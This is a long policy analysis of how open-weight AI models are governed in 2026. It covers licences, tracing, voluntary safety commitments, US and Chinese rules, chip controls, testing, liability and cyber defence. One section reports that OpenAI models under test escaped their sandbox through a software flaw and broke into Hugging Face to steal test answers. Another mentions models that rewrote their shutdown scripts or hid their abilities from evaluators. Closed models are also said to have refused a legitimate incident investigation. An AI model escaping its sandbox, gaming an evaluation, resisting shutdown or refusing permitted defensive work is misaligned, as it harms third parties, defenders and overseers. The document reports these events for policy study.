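Tse and colleagues' thresholds also change, but in response to changes in society's defences. A developer has a better reason to relax its rules when hospitals have repaired their software than when a competitor has released an equally dangerous model. The drawback is that nobody has a figure for resilience comparable to a competitor's test score, which DeepSeek can look up in an afternoon.

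### Licences, hosting platforms and tracing

Developers can use a licence to influence what people do with a model after release. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, and Thinking Machines chose Apache 2.0 for Inkling. Both licences make adoption easy by allowing people to use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose, but neither gives the developer grounds to object to a harmful use. Other licences ban particular uses, but Tse and colleagues, citing Xu and colleagues (2026), say that platforms do not reliably preserve these restrictions when people upload modified copies. A company that downloads such a copy may never learn that the original came with conditions.

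Platforms that host models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, have more practical power than a licence. They can require a model card, check who is downloading a sensitive model, and remove copies altered for crime. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms, along with the companies that run downloaded models for customers, as the main remaining points of control. But a platform can act only on files it hosts, and people can share weights directly. Strict rules on the big platforms would therefore stop casual users but push committed ones elsewhere.

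Tracing methods are meant to show where a model or its output came from. Researchers can compare an unknown model with known ones to infer which it descends from. Developers can watermark the weights so that they can recognise a copy even after someone has changed it. Others have proposed a searchable map of public models and how they are related. If police seized a criminal group's server, these methods might show that it held an altered DeepSeek model, but not necessarily who altered it. A skilled person can also defeat these methods with some effort.

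Tracing also provides little information about models that learned from another model's answers. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Inkling is not a modified copy of Kimi, so comparing their weights would probably not reveal the connection.

Marking the output is harder still. A hosted service can add a hidden watermark to everything it produces, but someone who runs the weights can skip that step or train away a watermark built into the model. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's framework for managing advanced AI as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release remain underdeveloped. Thinking Machines proposes monitoring before release, which avoids that problem but cannot reveal uses that people invent later.

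### Who checks?

Apart from legal duties in some places, these commitments are voluntary. The developers wrote them and mostly decide for themselves whether they have met them.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent from those who manage its release. This separation should help, but the committee still consists mainly of people whose employer gains from a successful launch. 刘 doubts that companies will always follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

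DeepSeek says that its future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. But it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, according to ChinaTechNews. That analysis would be most useful to outsiders before the release, while there is still time to point out a mistake.

On 4 December, the day after the summary of the policy appeared, 观察者网 noticed that it had gone from DeepSeek's website and described its contents from copies that other people had saved. The removal shows how little holds a company to a voluntary document, though DeepSeek may be revising the policy rather than dropping it. The company had planned to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

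Outside evaluators provide a better check, but there are few of them and they work closely with the companies. Concordia AI helped write the red lines DeepSeek uses, wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's request. To its credit, it published an unflattering result about that model's behaviour at shutdown. Thinking Machines likewise chose the four organisations that tested Inkling.

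Even this much checking is unusual. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers in an October 2026 analysis. The developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the others may have been small or minor versions that needed little testing, but outsiders can't check this when developers publish nothing.

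Governments could provide a stronger check on releases. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Because they didn't, Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Publishing the weights lets outsiders check the model card, so a developer that expects this has a reason to be honest. But if outsiders find that the developer underestimated the danger, people who would misuse the model will already have it.

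## What can governments do about models built elsewhere?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required an export licence before any foreign person could use them. Most of the world went without the models for almost three weeks, as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. The order worked because Anthropic's customers had no copies of the models.

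The US government can't order a company in Beijing to withdraw a model. Even if the Chinese government told Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

A government has power over the companies, people and equipment on its own territory. It can forbid a domestic developer from publishing weights, or fine a domestic company for using foreign ones. It can influence a foreign developer only through something that developer wants, such as chips or customers. An attacker in a third country who downloads the weights may never deal with that government or the developer's.

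### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distillation. Senior officials spent weeks discussing options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

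On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compared open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. The letter began with 25 signers, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August. The signers argued that being closed doesn't make a model safe, since people can still breach or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They added that relying on a few closed models makes each one a point of failure. They wanted policymakers to address misappropriation through targeted laws and contracts without restricting distillation itself, which they considered a normal way to improve models.

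Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. That fear has little to do with open weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army.

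Amodei's second concern is misuse and loss of control, which he thinks open weights may make worse. But he argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help with this either. He asked instead for three measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

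The administration backed away from the harshest options, at least for the time being, and turned to making American models more competitive.

### Who would profit from each policy?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. The charge is plausible on its face, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had by then signed the letter against restricting open weights.

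The letter's supporters had money at stake too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

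Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. If he is right that it would also do almost nothing about misuse, "protectionist" is a fair description. His own proposals would help Anthropic as well. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, and action on distillation protects the answers it sells. Mandatory testing would help Anthropic less clearly, because it would bind Anthropic too, and he would exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities.

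Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain, so it's more useful to ask which unsafe developers and users each measure would reach.

### Bans on use

American banks, hospitals and software companies would comply with a ban on using Chinese models, but criminals and foreign attackers could go on downloading the weights.

A ban could serve other purposes, such as keeping a model with a hidden backdoor out of a power company. It would also cost Chinese developers some of the money they earn from hosted access, which might slow the next model from a developer that depended heavily on American customers. But a ban would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios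 (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*) that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

The US government could get much of the effect of a ban on Chinese models without passing one. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to deter regulated companies from using them. He also saw a danger that, if the government went further and the big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers", which would probably do less filtering and monitoring.

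Sanctions target the developer directly, unlike a ban on its customers. They could cut it off from American suppliers and banks, and the threat of this might persuade it to change its behaviour. But sanctions would improve safety only if the government said what the developer could do to avoid them, such as submitting each model for testing before publishing the weights. Sanctions that punish a company for distillation or for being Chinese give it no reason to test more carefully.

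### Chip controls

Chip controls affect developers before they have a model to publish. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, though it has licensed some sales of less powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200.

Until recently the ban had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect immediately. American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, the limit is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences because someone might divert the chips. The Korea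 Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and several other countries must identify their end users.

A rough calculation shows what 330 chips can do. Suppose each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second during training. Then a training run of *C* operations takes

time = C ÷ (330 × 10¹⁵) seconds

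A run the size of Kimi K2.5's, about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would take 330 chips about 200 days. The Chinese models with the most training so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same chips nearly two years. A run of 10²⁶ would take them almost ten years. A company that stayed under the limit could still train a decent model, but it would fall behind. It could also try to spread a larger run over several data centres, which is one reason identifying the end users matters.

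The same 330 chips are more than enough to run K3, and fine-tuning a smaller model takes far fewer. So chip controls can slow the development of new dangerous models but won't stop anyone from misusing those already released. They also don't restrict developers in America and allied countries, who can buy the chips freely.

Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. This is probably the strongest case for any measure aimed at a foreign developer, since chips, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded. But people can smuggle them, and American agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Developers can also make up for scarce chips with better methods, as Moonshot may have done with K2.5.

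Chip controls also apply to careful and careless developers alike. A Chinese company that filtered its training data and tested every model thoroughly would lose access to the same chips as one that did neither. The controls make cooperation harder too. China's Foreign Ministry said that the new rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures" in response.

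### Measures against distillation

A closed developer can limit distillation by checking who its customers are and blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk. Amodei wants the government to deter it as well. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, considers Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, which suggests trade penalties are possible.

Such measures would slow developers that depend on copying American closed models and miss those that rely on their own training.

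Drafting a rule is difficult because ordinary developers distil too, as Thinking Machines did when it used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. Suppose Kimi had been trained on Claude's answers without permission. Inkling would then have been trained indirectly on some of Claude's answers, and Thinking Machines might not know it. Penalising every model trained this way would punish companies that did nothing wrong, but developers could easily evade a rule that covered only the first copy by distilling through an intermediary.

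It is also hard to prove that a model was distilled from a closed one, meaning trained on its outputs. A model's weights contain little evidence of distillation, so the best evidence is usually in the records of the closed model's developer, which competes with the developer it accuses. Supporters of open models worry that officials could restrict independently developed models by mistake. A fair procedure would at least let someone other than the accuser examine the records.

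### Testing before release, and the law as it stands

Mandatory testing would aim directly at dangerous models, whatever their country of origin or method of training. None of the main powers requires it of every capable open-weight model. Their rules also pick out different models:

| Rules | Models they single out | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with more than 10²⁵ training operations, or that the European Commission designates | Full duties for these models, lighter ones for the rest |
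| US framework of 2026 | Those with the most advanced hacking abilities | Exempt |
| China's draft export controls | Those with at least 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters, or in a global top ten | Export licence, possibly automatic |

US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary testing programme. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), three agencies had to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it, down from 90 in a May draft. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

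The administration finished the framework in early August but had still not published it in September. People familiar with it told reporters that it leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported the exemption for American models, and *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported it for Chinese ones.

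The exemption seems backwards, because the government checks models that their developers can withdraw but not models that nobody can withdraw. But there are arguments for it. Open models trail the best closed ones, so by the time an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, the government has probably tested a closed model at that level. The government can also test an open model without asking anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. And a voluntary programme gives the government little influence over Moonshot. If the programme covered only American open-weight models, it might delay them while their Chinese rivals went ahead. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also doubts that restricting American developers would keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's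 approach to AI safety*).

These reasons don't hold for an American open-weight model that would be the first downloadable model at its level of capability. A test on a closed model at the same level would have shown the danger, and that model's developer could respond by adding filters and banning users. The open model's developer could not enforce such measures on downloaded copies, so it would need to know about the danger before publishing. The government would have no agreed way to tell it to wait.

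For closed models, the programme may be less voluntary than its name suggests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "'voluntary' in name only", and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. The June letter to Anthropic makes their warning easy to believe.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model, and foreign ones don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and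 information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. K3 might not qualify, because its licence makes some large businesses sign a separate agreement.

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering, though this protection does little once the weights are public.

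A limit based on computing power can treat similar models very differently. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was far above the EU's limit and K2.5 was below it, though their scores were close. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. These powers give the Commission real influence over Mistral and foreign companies that want European customers, but much less over a developer that only posts weights on a foreign website.

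The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. The code emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation, and warning the companies that will build on the model.

**China.** On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls and took comments for a month. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licences would cover the weights, source code and training methods of any large model that meets one of the criteria in the table. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports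 that the rule applies to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, which could make the rule much narrower.

The Chinese rules would still leave plenty of room for open release. They would exempt technology that is already public and allow simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. Since 16 October exporters have also had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, though the announcement doesn't make clear whether posting weights online counts as an export. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, after this requirement took effect.

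Size is a poor guide to danger here too. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and only four had at least 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, which was very good at writing exploits, has about 744 billion. A model like it would need a licence only if it made a top-ten list. That is quite possible, because the draft counts rankings for specialised abilities, usage and training efficiency. However, the draft does not specify who would do the ranking.

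The proposed ban on exporting hacking tools fits the danger better. Ding and Anderson say it would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Depending on how officials interpret "capable", the ban could include almost any good coding model, even K3.1 Pro without its security data, or it might cover only programs built for attacks. Still, the Chinese government can intervene with Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai before they publish anything, which the American government cannot do.

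China has also published advice that addresses open weights more directly. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, says that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open models, and that developers can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, because outsiders have trouble checking their safety mechanisms. The framework makes recommendations but does not require tests. It also lists other countries' export controls, which are Amodei's first safety measure, among the risks to the AI supply chain.

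A stronger American law could require every sufficiently capable model to pass a test before release, and could shut foreign developers out of the American market if they refused. The law would apply to American developers and to foreign ones that want to sell hosted access in the United States. It would not stop a foreign developer willing to give up that market from publishing its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part.

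The law would also need to specify what happens when a model fails a test. A closed developer could strengthen its filters and try again, but an open-weight developer might have to train a new version without the dangerous knowledge, or not publish at all. Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports, and fines for companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without these parts. Testing every six months makes sense for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the most important test comes before the first download, because later tests can only warn people about a model that is already public.

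### Duties for hosts, and liability

Most people can't run a model the size of K3 on their own machines, so a rule for the companies that host it would reach many users. The Trump administration has considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. The requirements could include filters, identity checks and reporting of serious abuse.

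Such rules would apply just as well to a model from a developer that did no testing. But they would miss groups that own chips or rent them in a country without such rules, as well as capable small models such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which need much less hardware. Ball's warning about sketchier providers also applies here. Rules for download platforms would reach even fewer determined attackers, because they can share files directly.

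Liability makes a company pay for harm it could have prevented, including harm to people who aren't its customers. A court could ask whether an American developer took reasonable care before publishing a model, or whether a host ignored obvious signs of an attack. But somebody has to trace the harm to a particular model, which several people may have altered. The victim also needs a defendant whom the court can force to pay. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese users adapted Meta's models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. Meta had legal grounds to object but little practical means of stopping them.

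Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows. A company worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it, and it knows this when deciding how careful to be. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer would want to see test results before offering cover. But no insurer could pay for an engineered pandemic either, so a government worried about one would have to rely on prevention.

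If the law made hosts responsible for everything their customers did, they would probably stop hosting open-weight models, including the harmless ones. It would be better to hold them responsible for specific failures, such as not checking who was renting a hundred chips.

### Could the United States and China agree on common tests?

An international agreement could cover developers that one country's law does not. It might need only a few members at first, because nearly all the capable open-weight models of late 2026 come from China, the United States or the EU. Rules in those three places would cover most of the developers able to publish a dangerous model, though that share will fall as training gets cheaper.

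At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful but would fall well short of a common test, because each government would still decide for itself what to test and what to do about the results.

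The Chinese and American governments' stated fears overlap a good deal. China's Commerce Ministry justified the draft export controls partly by citing the risk that non-state actors would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, which the American testing programme also addresses. Both governments talk about keeping AI under human control, and Framework 3.0 describes models that rewrote their shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from evaluators. In Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them.

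China and the United States disagree more about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to play the main role. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent told CNBC that the leaders did agree that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

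Hacking would be a difficult place for the American and Chinese governments to start shared testing of AI models. Each wants to defend its own networks and may also want to break into the other's. China's state security minister has warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten Chinese infrastructure. Each side would learn from a shared hacking test what the other's models can do. The test that the American programme uses is also classified.

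Cooperation on biological risks looks more promising. A pandemic would not stay in the country the attacker chose, and neither government gains if a small group learns to start one. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on this may be possible because it is in China's interest too. The two governments could agree on a set of harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, a worst-case test with the model's refusals removed, and a score above which developers would not publish weights. Each government could test its own companies' models, so nobody would have to hand over unreleased weights.

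Open weights would make such an agreement easier to check. Once a developer published a model, the other government could download it and repeat the test, which would expose a false report. Closed models can't be checked this way, which is a problem if the most dangerous model is one that never leaves an army's servers, as in Amodei's example.

In a letter of 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to go further and support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. At the September summit, Trump rejected slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up." His reason was that the United States was ahead by at least a year. If the lead is closer to the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated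 for hacking, the United States has less time than Trump thinks before a comparable Chinese model is available to everyone, and more to gain from a test that Chinese developers would also have to pass.

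## Can defences keep up once dangerous capabilities are widely available?

No government can reach every developer or recall a downloaded model. Some researchers therefore conclude that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever anyone does, and that most effort should go into preparing for them.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the falling cost of training AI models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, rules for developers have to cover smaller and smaller ones, and perhaps one day private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm a capability does once people have it. They compare this to climate policy, in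 which countries try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) adds that although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, a terrorist only needs one that is good enough, and what once took a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to trying to control nuclear weapons if a bomb had needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

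Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying the open release of new ones.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that a society relying on it would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. But they accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time, so they are closer to supporters of staged release than their criticism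 of restriction suggests.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and it causes damage. Developers and regulators work on the first two steps. Adaptation covers the other three, where society can make the dangerous use harder or riskier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Toner's examples of biological defences fit the same scheme.

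| Measure | Cyberattack on a hospital | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Agreements that help police catch attackers abroad | Screening of orders for DNA |
| Defend | Finding and fixing software flaws | Early detection and protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backup power and a practised plan for restoring systems | Treatments, and vaccines that factories can produce quickly |

Choosing the measures is part of a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, work out possible responses, carry out the best ones and assess whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They admit it can be slow, since decades passed between the discovery that smoking was deadly and serious action against it.

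Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the companies bear most of the cost.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. It then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

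Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but that they refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

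The company switched to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. It ran the model on its own servers, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen passwords had to leave its systems. The model also helped decipher most of the agent's encrypted code, according to the later reconstruction quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

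On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for them and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to take them.

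OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that it did not recognise the attack as its own models' work until 20 July.

Supporters of open weights often cite this incident. It is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, because an open-weight model did urgent work that better closed models refused. But the attacking models were closed, so the incident provides little evidence about how much released weights help attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures". It advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves, and test it, before they need it.

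Closed developers can also give trusted defenders a version of their model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Joining earlier would have helped with the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen passwords to another company.

### How Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from everyone else. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). They search their own software for flaws and fix what they find before attackers have a comparable model.

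The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also searches open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. This takes more steps:

1. The model reports a suspected flaw.
2. A person at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
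3. If nobody has fixed the flaw yet, Anthropic reports it privately to the software's maintainers.
4. The maintainers normally have 90 days to fix it before Anthropic publishes the details. If they finish sooner, Anthropic waits about 45 days after the patch so that users can install it.

Finding software flaws is now easier than patching them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). That is an increase of 532 patches in 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At this rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

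The real backlog may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports, many according to critics, are wrong. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity also found just 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, far fewer than on its dashboard.

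The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports by November and found that 19 did not describe security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By contrast, professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's new scanner and rejected only one as invalid, though 11 were duplicates or already known, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The scanner sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers but gives the volunteers more to check.

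Companies that fix their own code move faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access therefore seems to help most where those who receive the report have paid engineers to act on it.

### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch doesn't protect people until they install it, and in the meantime attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has attacked Firefox in a similar way.

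Most organisations take weeks or months to install patches:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Installing patches for flaws that attackers are known to use (Verizon) | 43 days, median |
| The same step, in Moody's data | 87 days, median |
| Attackers' first use of a serious flaw (Rapid7) | 3 days on average |

The Verizon figure comes from Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), which also gives a median of 32 days for a year earlier. The longer figure comes from *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The figure for the attackers' time comes from the security company Rapid7. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Rapid7's data for the third quarter.

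If attackers start using a flaw after three days, an organisation that takes 43 days to fix it is exposed for 40 days, and one that takes 87 days is exposed for 84. These figures are only a rough guide to the danger from flaws that attackers do use, because the companies measured different groups of flaws and attackers never use most flaws.

Even a quick fix can be slow to reach users. In October, Linux developers made a four-line change to fix a flaw that could let a stranger take over certain servers across the internet. Two weeks later, two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still didn't have the fix, according to an early November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In the meantime, administrators could protect themselves by switching off a networking feature that few of them needed.

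Measures like that may matter more than faster patching. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, told an audience in May that asking people to patch faster had become pointless because there were too many patches, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Pinto recommends limiting what an intruder can reach, for example by dividing a network into separate parts. A hospital that does this might lose its appointment system to an attacker but keep its ventilators running.

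So far, defenders have coped better than these delays suggest. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with about 100 a month last year. The following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that, of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 are on the US government's list of those attackers have used. Rapid7 finds that people still run most attacks and that criminals have been slow to adopt AI agents. That could change quickly, since a gang can try an agent without retraining its staff or getting safety approval.

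### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

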